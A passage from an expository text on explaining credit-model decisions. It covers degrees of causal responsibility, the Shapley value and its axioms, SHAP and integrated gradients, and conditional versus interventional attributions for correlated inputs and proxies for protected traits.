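These degrees are not shares, because they don't have to add up to 100%. The eleven voters' degrees total 183%, and the six voters' degrees total 600%. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the definition, warns that although the number lies between 0 and 1, it "does not act like probability at all". It measures how close something came to being decisive, so subtracting one voter's degree from 100% does not give the total for the others.

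Applied to the lender, the measure does better than a simple counterfactual when either ground suffices, because it no longer treats both as irrelevant:

| How the refusal came about | Counterfactual effect of score and officer | Degree of responsibility of score and officer |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 100% and 100% | 1 and 1 |
| Either suffices | 0% and 0% | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Officer decides first | 0% and 0% | 0 for the score; 1 or 1/2 for the officer |

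The officer's two possible values come from a problem that Chockler and Halpern illustrate with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the children are interchangeable and each gets 1/2. Once it also includes whose rock hit, Billy gets 0. Suzy gets 1 if we allow a case where she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit. If we rule that case out because Billy never misses, we must first imagine that he doesn't throw, and Suzy gets 1/2.

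The officer is in Suzy's position. The officer gets a 1 only if we imagine a lender that receives no refusal from the officer and still doesn't act on the score of 92 it has on file. That contradicts the lender's rules, so 1/2 seems more reasonable, though it's an odd answer for a refusal that the officer alone produced.

Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty by averaging responsibility over the possible situations, weighted by their probability, and they call the result the degree of blame. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it bears responsibility of 1 for the death and the others bear 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An auditor could average in the same way after a refusal. If the auditor thinks it equally likely that the score was decisive and that the officer never looked at it, the score's expected responsibility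 is 1/2. A score that was certainly one of two sufficient grounds also gets 1/2. Someone who reads "50%" therefore cannot tell whether the lender had two sufficient grounds for refusing or the auditor was unsure whether the score was used.

### Do causes come in degrees at all?

Sartorio (2020) argues in *More of a Cause?* that degrees of causation are an illusion, because at least two plausible ways of measuring them conflict and there is no principled way to choose between them. One measures how close a cause comes to being sufficient for the outcome, and the other how close it comes to being necessary. In *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, she gives the example of a dish made with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish but could have been replaced by any other beans, while the cilantro is a small ingredient that no other herb could replace. She thinks it makes no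 sense to ask which contributed more overall.

The two measures conflict in the same way in the lender's cases. The low score is necessary but not sufficient for the refusal when both grounds are needed, and sufficient but not necessary when either ground is enough. The two measures therefore rank the score's contribution in these cases in opposite orders.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, reply that the purpose can determine which measure to use, and that closeness to sufficiency is the right measure for assigning moral responsibility. In one case, it takes ten units of chemicals to kill off a species of fish in a river. Company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one. Both acts are necessary, so a measure of necessity gives both companies the maximum score, yet A seems more responsible.

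They also object to any measure that shrinks as the number of causes grows. If two companies each dump ten units, neither becomes less responsible because a third does the same. Thinking otherwise assumes that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, which the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy". Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the third company is added. A lender could exploit this by buying a second credit score that fails the same applicants, which would lower the first score's measured contribution even though it worked exactly as before.

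This is a good objection to using 1/(k + 1) in regulation, but sufficiency is much easier to measure for chemicals than for loans. Nine units can be compared with one unit, but a low score and an officer's no have no common unit. Philosophers usually use probabilities instead. At the lender where refusal needs both, with officers who say no to 90% of applicants, refusal follows 90% of low scores and 50% of officers' noes, so the low score comes closer to being sufficient. With the generous officers, the figures are 10% and 50%, so the officer's no comes closer. The measure therefore depends on other people's applications, the same kind of dependence Lewontin found in the analysis of variance.

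Kaiserman thinks causation is all-or-nothing but contributions to it come in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) explains his view with the example of Alice and Bob, who surround a tree together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Likewise, a score and an officer might together cause a refusal, with one contributing more than the other.

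Baron and colleagues ask, "contributed more what?" They imagine that one of them had the idea for the paper, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these is a real quantity and matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. They see no benefit in calling any one of these quantities the degree of causation.

Nor do they think that the quantities can be combined into an overall ranking. Here they rely on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting. No method of combining several rankings can always produce a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting these conditions:

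- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It puts one item above another whenever all the rankings do.
- It compares two items without regard to where a third stands.
- It doesn't simply copy one of the rankings every time.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three items, so it doesn't prevent a lender from ranking just the score and the officer. It applies once the ranking also includes a fixed rule or a second model.

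In the most recent reply, *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) point out that people readily give graded answers about the causes of single events, and that these answers follow a pattern. In experiments with cooking contests where one high score was enough for the team to win, participants gave each high scorer less causal credit when three members scored high than when only one did. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted these ratings closely.

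Baron and colleagues suspected that such ratings express confidence that something was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues answer with a study in which some participants were completely certain that something was a weak cause. They add that degrees of causation are useful even without a single measure. For example, someone with diabetes who has had a low blood glucose reading needs to know which of many causes to act on next time, and can choose whether to care most about the probability, timing or severity of another episode.

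The experiments are good evidence that applicants will understand a percentage on a notice and find it meaningful. They don't show that there is one correct percentage, and Illari and colleagues explicitly avoid taking a metaphysical position. The two camps are fairly close in practice, since both accept that necessity, sufficiency and changes in probability can come in degrees, and neither offers a single scale for every purpose. A lender that reported "60%" without naming the measure would get little support from either camp.

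### Shares found and shares assigned

Premise 1 is true if a share is a fact about the world, like the number of bricks each man laid, but false if people assign shares by a rule, because a rule can always make the numbers add up to 100%. The Shapley value gives the score and the officer half each, whether the refusal needed both of them or either alone was enough. A rule that always splits shares equally would do the same.

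A court dividing damages has to assign shares. Somebody must bear every dollar of the loss, so the shares must total 100% however the causes interacted, and the court can defend its rule as fair without claiming that the shares existed before it assigned them. Baron and colleagues describe two directors of a bankrupt company. One lost a million dollars through a common, mild form of negligence, and the other lost a hundred thousand through gross negligence. Dividing liability by losses would put 91% of it on the first director, whereas dividing it by negligence would put most of it on the second. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could apportion responsibility by comparing causes, starting with the different things people can mean when they call one cause "more important" than another. Colorado's statute avoids some of this difficulty by having courts determine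 relative fault.

A lender with a duty to inform should give facts that don't depend on the rule chosen for assigning shares, and it can do this for all three refusals without percentages. If both grounds were needed for the refusal, it can tell the applicant that a score of 110 would have been enough. If either sufficed, it should say that a better score alone would not have helped, because the officer had also found the file unsatisfactory. If the officer decided first, the notice should give the suspected forgery as the reason, and could add that the score would have blocked the loan anyway. An applicant told only "50%" might spend a year raising her score and be refused again over the letter.

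## The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value is the best-known rule for assigning shares of a joint result. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, all of which sound reasonable for people dividing money. Researchers now use the same rule to divide a model's output among its inputs. The mathematics is the same, but the reasons for accepting the axioms may not apply to models.

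### A game and its formula

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes the problem Shapley was solving, which is how to divide what all the players in a cooperative game earn together. The game consists of the players and a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each possible group S of players could earn without the others. The empty group earns 0.

A credit score can be treated as a game in which the inputs are the players and the change in score is the earnings. Suppose a lender's reference applicant, the baseline, scores 120, and we replace one or both of that applicant's details with the real applicant's.

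| Details taken from the real applicant | Score | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0 |
| Income | 110 | −10 |
| Credit history | 116 | −4 |
| Both | 100 | −20 |

If income joins first, it changes the score by −10. If it joins second, it changes the score by −16, from 116 to 100. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, −13. History changes the score by −4 when it joins first and by −10 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is −7. The two Shapley values add up to −20. The inputs' separate effects add up to only −14. The remaining −6 appears only when both inputs are present, and it is split equally between them.

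For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in group S. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which the inputs can join where exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining S.

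A Shapley share can be very different from a weight. Serrano applies the formula to a parliament of 100 seats in which a bill needs 51 votes to pass. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have 1 each. The party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, as much as either large party, because any two of those three make a majority. The single-seat parties never change the outcome and get nothing.

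### Two theorems

Shapley's four axioms are:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if two games are added together, group by group, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

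The lender's example shows why only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Any game is a sum of simple pieces, each worth a fixed amount when every member of some group of inputs is present and zero otherwise. The lender's game has three pieces, worth −10 when income is present, −4 when history is present, and −6 when both are. Within each piece, the null player axiom gives zero to inputs outside the group, and symmetry and completeness then require an equal split among those inside it. By additivity, each input's shares are summed across the pieces, so income gets −10 − 3 = −13 and history gets −4 − 3 = −7.

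The same method explains the figures in the earlier example, where the score was A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C. C gets half of each 10-point term, for a total of 10. A and B each get their own single point plus half of the 10-point term they share with C, for a total of 6 each.

Serrano thinks additivity has less moral content than the other axioms and is there mainly to keep the calculation simple. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced additivity and the null player axiom with one condition, monotonicity. It requires that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every group rises or stays the same, that player's share must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and completeness together.

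### Why opposite cases both get one half

In the lending cases from the last section, the players are the low score and the officer's no, and a group is worth 1 if it produces a refusal. When the refusal needs both, the second player to join adds 1 and the first adds nothing. When either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each player comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average contribution is one half in both cases.

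The Shapley value gives the same shares whether a refusal needs both grounds or either one suffices, because the two games are duals. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) defines the dual of a game as the game in which each group is worth what the whole would lose without it. If a refusal needs both grounds, removing either one loses the refusal, so in the dual game each ground is worth 1 alone, just as when either suffices. A player adds the same amount in a given order in one game as it does in the reverse order in the other. Because the Shapley value averages over all orders, it always gives a game and its dual the same shares. No amount of data or computing power would let it distinguish a necessary ground from a merely sufficient one in these cases.

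### How inputs became players

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces the use of the Shapley value in linear regression back to 1987. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) did much to popularize the value for explaining single outputs, in a version called SHAP.

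Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods all produced explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input. They asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy, which is completeness under another name.
- Missingness, which gives zero to any input that is absent from the case.
- Consistency, which is Young's monotonicity applied to two models. If a lender revises its model so that income counts for more in every combination, income's attribution must not fall.

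They proved that only the Shapley value has all three properties. Their value function gives the model's expected output when we know only the inputs in S. The starting value is the expected output when we know none of the inputs.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem has a gap. Young's version also required symmetry, which they left out because they thought consistency implied it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) both give counterexamples using a rule that fixes one order in advance and gives each input whatever it adds in that order. In van Batenburg's example, two interchangeable inputs are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The rule gives 2 to one and 1 to the other, yet it satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. Van Batenburg repaired the theorem by restoring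 symmetry and tidying some of the definitions. The error is small, but symmetry stops a lender from choosing a convenient order. If history always comes first, for instance, the worked example gives income −16 and history −4.

### Computing it

The formula needs the value of every group of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of groups. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, and thirty form about a billion. For the Chinese lender whose system uses more than 20,000 variables, the number of groups has over 6,000 digits. An additive model avoids the problem because each input adds the same amount to any group it joins. For most other models, software has to estimate the values or exploit the model's structure.

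The simplest estimator draws joining orders at random, adds the inputs one at a time, and averages how much each one changes the model's output. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead fits an additive formula to the model's outputs for a selection of groups, weighted so that the best fit gives the Shapley values. In the worked example, this means finding two numbers that add up to −20 and are as close as possible to −10 and −4. Those targets add up to −14, and the sum of squared errors is smallest when the remaining −6 is split equally, which gives −13 and −7 again. With more inputs, very small and very large groups get the most weight. Among ten inputs, a group of one gets 70 times as much weight as a group of five. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model than random ordering for similar accuracy.

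Many credit models consist of decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions until each reaches an endpoint with a score. TreeSHAP, a 2018 algorithm by Lundberg and others, computes Shapley values from the tree itself, without sampling. Where an input is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training cases that went each way. This is fast because a tree has far fewer endpoints than there are possible groups of inputs. But the weighting relies on an assumption about how applicants' details are related, and the algorithm is exact only under that assumption. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg about it, he replied that the inputs implicitly follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

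### Integrated gradients

The Shapley value switches each input from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for neural networks that moves all the inputs together, gradually, in a straight line from the baseline to the case:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model, x is the case and x′ is the baseline. As the number α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves along a straight line from the baseline to the case. The expression in square brackets is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with input i at that point on the line. The method averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the change in input i from the baseline to the case.

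The lender that multiplied income by years of history scores an applicant with 40 thousand and 4 years 340 below a reference applicant with 50 thousand and 10 years, counting income in thousands. Integrated gradients divides this gap using averages along the straight line between the two applicants. History averages 7 years, so income gets −10 × 7 = −70. Income averages 45 thousand, so history gets −6 × 45 = −270. The Shapley value gives the same two numbers here. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if we cut each input's move into many tiny steps and treat every step as a player, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the steps shrink, provided the model is smooth.

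The two methods often disagree, however. Suppose a score is the lower of two ratings, the baseline has 0 on both, and the applicant has 5 and 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score of 1 to the second rating, because that rating is the lower one all along the line from the baseline to the applicant, so it limits the score. The Shapley value gives each rating half, because raising either one alone leaves the score at 0, so both are needed. Both attributions are sensible readings of the formula. (Sundararajan and Najmi discuss this example but give the Shapley split as 2.5 and −1.5, which doesn't follow from their own definition.)

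Both methods also satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms in their versions for continuous inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods do, so singling out one method requires further conditions. For the Shapley value, one of these is that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not lower its attribution. For integrated gradients, the corresponding condition is proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the inputs. An applicant or a regulator has no obvious reason to insist on one of these conditions and not the other.

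The original case for integrated gradients included claims of uniqueness that later work refuted with counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of methods. Integrated gradients still can't be used on decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and so have no useful gradient.

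### Are these the right demands on an explanation?

Serrano describes the Shapley value as a good answer to a question about fairness, on the principle that players who contribute more should get more. An input such as income can't be treated unfairly the way a business partner can, so each axiom needs a different justification when the players are inputs.

#### Additivity

Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and not nearly as innocent as the other axioms. An applicant faces one model, and it is unclear why an explanation of that model should depend on what would happen if its output were added to another model's.

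One reply is that lenders do add models together. A forest of decision trees averages its trees' scores, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that its attributions should be the average of theirs. Additivity also helps when a lender compares an applicant with many reference cases. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that averaging the attributions from each comparison gives the same result as a single calculation on the averaged outputs.

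Kumar and colleagues concede that dropping additivity can have bad results. They consider a rule that gives null inputs nothing and divides the total equally among the others. The first lender's formula is 2 × income + 3 × history. If an applicant is 1 thousand short of the reference income and 6 years short of the reference history, the rule gives each input −10. The Shapley value gives income −2 and history −18, which is plainly better.

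They respond that the Shapley value does equally badly on models that aren't additive. Suppose a model multiplies several independent inputs, each of which averages zero in the population. If any input is unknown, the expected product is zero, so only the full set of inputs has any value. The Shapley value therefore divides the product equally, regardless of the inputs' sizes. For example, inputs of 10 and 0.1 have a product of 1, and each gets half.

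This objection is partly right. Equal shares are defensible because doubling either input would double the product. But adding 1 to the larger input raises the product by 0.1, while adding 1 to the smaller raises it by 10. Equal shares would not tell an applicant which input to work on.

Young's theorem is the defenders' best reply because it doesn't assume additivity. It relies instead on consistency, which is easier to justify. An auditor comparing last year's model with this year's would be misled if income's attribution fell even though its effect had grown in every combination of features. But this reason applies to people who compare models, not to an applicant trying to understand a single refusal.

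#### Completeness

The −6 in the worked example is divided only because completeness requires one number per input, with the numbers adding up to −20.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People would normally explain the wings by the temperature, since it was necessary, and Kumar and colleagues think an additive split conflicts with that explanation. But for a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so it also ranks temperature first. The fractions still don't show that the temperature was necessary and the mutations were interchangeable.

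A defender can answer that a full list of interactions would be too long to read. Ten inputs have 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, any of which may interact. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe choosing a rule as choosing how to summarise the values of all the groups in one number per input. They regard completeness as the one essential axiom, because it ties the attribution to the quantity that someone wants explained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue more narrowly that completeness is desirable where the model's output is used as a number, as when it sets an insurance premium. Completeness is less useful to someone who failed a cut-off and needs to know how to pass.

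There is also a decent argument for splitting the interaction in half. The −6 appears when we start from the reference applicant and move towards the real one. If we start from the real applicant instead, restoring the reference income alone raises the score by 16, restoring the history alone raises it by 10, and restoring both raises it by 20. The separate effects now add up to 6 points more than the joint effect, instead of 6 points less. Of all fixed splits, only an even one gives income 13 points in both directions.

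#### Symmetry and the null player

The symmetry axiom gives equal credit to inputs that play the same part in the value function, even when one caused the other. Someone who loses a job and then falls behind on payments might reasonably want the effects of both attributed to the job loss. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They object that the attribution then depends on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

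The null player axiom, which gives a share of zero to any input that does nothing, looks the safest of the four, but an input with a share of zero may still have affected the score. In a model with two inputs, for example, if income raises the score by 6 when it joins first and lowers it by 6 when it joins second, its Shapley value is 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and cases, an input relevant to the prediction gets 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. The paper counts an input as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that is enough to fix the prediction, which isn't what the Shapley value measures. The result is a strong reason not to use the Shapley value to list the inputs that determined a verdict, but it doesn't refute the value as a way of dividing a score.

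### What changing an axiom produces

Each axiom excludes some other way of dividing the −20. In the table, the lender also collects a postcode that the model ignores.

| Requirement dropped | A rule this permits | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | −13 | −7 | 0 |
| Symmetry | History always joins first | −16 | −4 | 0 |
| Additivity | Equal split among inputs with any effect | −10 | −10 | 0 |
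| Null player | Equal split among all inputs | −6.67 | −6.67 | −6.67 |
| Completeness | Separate effects only | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The last row leaves −6 unassigned. A lender that reported it as a third item, "income and history together", would be using an interaction index, which assigns a number to a group of inputs rather than to a single input. Game theorists have several such indices, which differ mainly in how they handle interactions among larger groups. The simplest uses the pieces from the uniqueness proof, which Il Idrissi and colleagues call Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi. For two inputs, the list of dividends is short enough to print in a notice, and it gives more information than −13 and −7 do.

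Dropping completeness while keeping the other axioms leads to a family of rules called semivalues, on which *WeightedSHAP* (2022) builds its attributions. The best-known apart from the Shapley value itself is the Banzhaf value:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value gives every group equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every order equal weight. The two values are the same with two inputs but can differ with three. Suppose a suggestion to refuse requires shortfalls in income, length of history and record of payments. The Shapley value gives each input a third. An input makes the difference only if the other two are already present, which is true of one of the four groups those two can form, so the Banzhaf value gives each input a quarter, for a total of 75%. In the parliament with three pivotal parties, each has a Banzhaf value of one half, for a total of 150%.

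Totals like these would confuse most readers of a refusal notice, but the Banzhaf value has an advantage. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes that it satisfies 2-efficiency in place of completeness. Under 2-efficiency, when two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. Suppose the lender merges length of history and record of payments into a single input. The merged input's Banzhaf value is one half, the same as the two inputs had together. Their combined Shapley share falls from two-thirds to one half, although the lender treats every applicant exactly as before.

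The choice may matter less for rankings. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that the two values often rank inputs similarly in practice, which may be enough for a law that requires principal reasons. Defenders of the Shapley value can also cite *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), which compares how far attributions can shift when the values of the groups change slightly. The Banzhaf value is the most stable semivalue, but the Shapley value is the most stable of the rules that average over joining orders, which guarantees that the attributions add up. This is a better practical argument than most of the axioms provide, although stability doesn't show that an attribution measures the right thing.

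### What the axioms leave open

All of these results take the value function as given. The 1953 theorem identifies one way to divide −20 once someone has supplied the −10 and the −4, but not how to obtain those numbers. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the axioms govern only how to aggregate the values of the groups, and that a good rule for dividing "cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". Sundararajan and Najmi go further and call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explanations, because researchers have used many different value functions and got very different results. Their criticism is fair when someone cites the theorem as proof that a SHAP chart is the one correct explanation, but it is too harsh on the theorem itself, which still rules out arbitrary ways of dividing the total in a given game.

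In the system with inputs A, B and C, the attribution for the same case depends on the choice of value function v. If v is the score, C gets the largest share, as before. If v is whether the system acts, C is a null player and gets 0, while A and B get half each. Each attribution is the only one that satisfies every axiom for its value function.

Even when everyone agrees to explain the score, the value function must specify a score for an applicant whose income is known but whose credit history is not. The formula can't produce one without a number for history. The worked example used the reference applicant's history. A lender could instead average the score over the histories of all its past applicants, or only over those of applicants with a similar income. Each choice can give a different value in place of the example's "−10", and the theorem then yields a different unique attribution.

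## Correlated inputs

If income and credit history are unrelated, filling in a missing history from all past applicants gives the same average score as filling it in only from those with a similar income. But people with higher incomes tend to be older, and older people have had longer to build up a history. When inputs are correlated like this, the two averages can differ, so "the score without credit history" has at least two meanings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the value function, which defines the score when inputs are missing, "often the most consequential modelling choice" in attributions based on the Shapley value.

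### Two ways to fill in a missing input

The conditional value function fills in the missing inputs with what the known ones predict:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x is the applicant, X is a person drawn at random from the population, and E means the average. The formula gives the model's average output among people who match the applicant on every input in group S.

The interventional value function fills in the missing inputs independently of the known ones:

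v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

R stands for the inputs outside S. The applicant keeps their own values for S, and the values for R come from randomly chosen people. With either function, we subtract the model's average output so that the empty group has a value of 0.

Suppose a model's output is the applicant's income, and the file also includes years of education, which the model does not use. Both inputs follow a bell curve and are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their correlation is 0.8, and this applicant scores 1 on both. The best estimate of someone's income from their education is then 0.8 times their education.

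| Inputs known | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional attribution is 1 for income and 0 for education. With the conditional function, income contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added after education, so its attribution is the average, 0.6. Education contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after income, so it gets 0.4, or 40% of the output, even though the model ignores it.

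This doesn't break the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, and there education on its own is worth 0.8. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that people care instead about whether the axiom holds for the model, which it doesn't in this example.

Conditional values are also hard to calculate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as a disadvantage that someone has to model how the missing inputs depend on the known ones. Looking up matching people in the data instead can give badly misleading results. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else shares any of the applicant's exact values, any one input identifies the applicant, and every input gets an equal attribution whatever formula the model uses. In their example, a model of diabetes progression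 used only three of its ten inputs, but adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten the same attribution. Counting near matches reduces the problem, but they found no clear rule for how close a match must be.

### Impossible people

The interventional method has the opposite defect. It combines details from different people, so it runs the model on people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the method can combine one person's "never married" with another's "husband". The training data included nobody like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the attribution.

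This does no harm in an additive model, but it matters when inputs interact. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a mortgage and make mortgage payments, and the other half do neither. Three models each give one point, for different things. They agree about every real applicant, but not about someone with a mortgage and no payments. For an applicant who has both, the attributions are:

| The model gives a point for | Interventional: mortgage, payments | Conditional: mortgage, payments |
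|---|---|---|
| Having a mortgage | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Making payments | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Having both | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The conditional method uses only the models' outputs for real people, so it can't distinguish the three models. The interventional method distinguishes them only by relying on outputs for people the lender will never encounter.

Impossible combinations of inputs do occur, though rarely. If a clerk forgets to tick "makes payments", the lender's file describes a person who couldn't exist, and whether the applicant loses a point depends on which model the lender uses. An applicant who disputes an error in one field therefore has good reason to prefer the interventional answer.

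### Changing the file or changing the person

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional method by separating a person's real income from the number that goes into the model. Changing the number changes the output but not the person's education, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary distribution. This requires knowing only one causal fact, that a model's inputs cause its output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional function, then treated the inputs as independent to simplify the calculation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this shortcut was the right method, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional function more accurately were making it worse.

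According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, arguing that querying the model on unrealistic cases gives implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and tested one case for each side. In the first test, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

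This test was almost certain to favor the interventional method, because in a linear model an input's interventional attribution is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets that input to the average. The result does show that conditional attributions can lead an applicant to work on inputs that the model barely uses. But real applicants can't always change one input at a time. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job also resets their years in the job.

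For the second test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. Their model was a lasso, which tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others, so a gene that affected the response could easily have no weight. Conditional attributions restored some of the credit to such genes. An elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, had much the same effect without changing the value function.

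An applicant who asks why a lender refused them wants to know what that lender's model did with their file, and the interventional method answers that question. A biologist looking for the causes of a drug response is asking a different question.

### When one input causes another

Neither method takes account of why income and education are correlated. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function that does:

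v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means that someone sets the inputs in S to the applicant's values in the real world, which can also change other inputs. Giving a person more education would raise their income, and therefore the output of a model that uses only income. Janzing and colleagues also write their method with a "do", hence the name "interventional", but they change only the numbers in the file.

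Frye and colleagues keep the conditional function and drop the symmetry axiom instead. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders that place known causes before their effects. Kumar and colleagues criticised this proposal.

The next table shows the results of all four methods for the model that uses only income. The correlation is still 0.8 and the applicant still has a 1 on both inputs, but the unused input and the reason for the correlation vary. Each cell gives income's attribution first.

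| Unread input | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, which raises income | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Rent, which rises with income | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A sibling's income, through shared upbringing | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Health, which affects income and is affected by it | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

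The conditional method gives the sibling's income 0.4, although a raise for the sibling would do nothing for the applicant. Asymmetric values also give it credit, because neither sibling's income comes before the other's in the causal order. The causal method correctly gives it zero. It can also split each attribution into a direct effect and an indirect one that works through other inputs, and education's 0.4 is entirely indirect.

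It is harder to say whether education deserves 0.4 or 0.8. Heskes and colleagues think that people often put most of the blame on the root cause of a chain of events, which would favour the asymmetric answer. They also found that asymmetric values can change when a causal link of zero strength is added. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is a yes. Each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If an analyst declares that one input comes before the other but has no effect on it, the attributions change to 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second.

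Both methods depend on causal claims that can't be derived from the model and its data. *shapr* (2025) describes software for calculating these values. The user must put the inputs in at least a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, also specify which groups of inputs have a hidden common cause. A lender could probably defend the claim that age comes before income, but with 20,000 variables, nobody would know the causal order of most pairs.

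### Proxies for a protected trait

An input is a proxy for a protected trait if it lets a model treat people differently by that trait without using the trait itself. Suppose a lender leaves age out of its model but includes length of credit history, which depends partly on age. If the model uses only credit history, the correlation between age and credit history is 0.8, and the applicant has a value of 1 for both, then the first row of the table applies, with age in place of education.

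The interventional attribution for age is correctly 0, since the model doesn't read age, but this doesn't rule out proxies. Any lender that deletes the protected column will get a 0 for it, even if the remaining columns track it closely.

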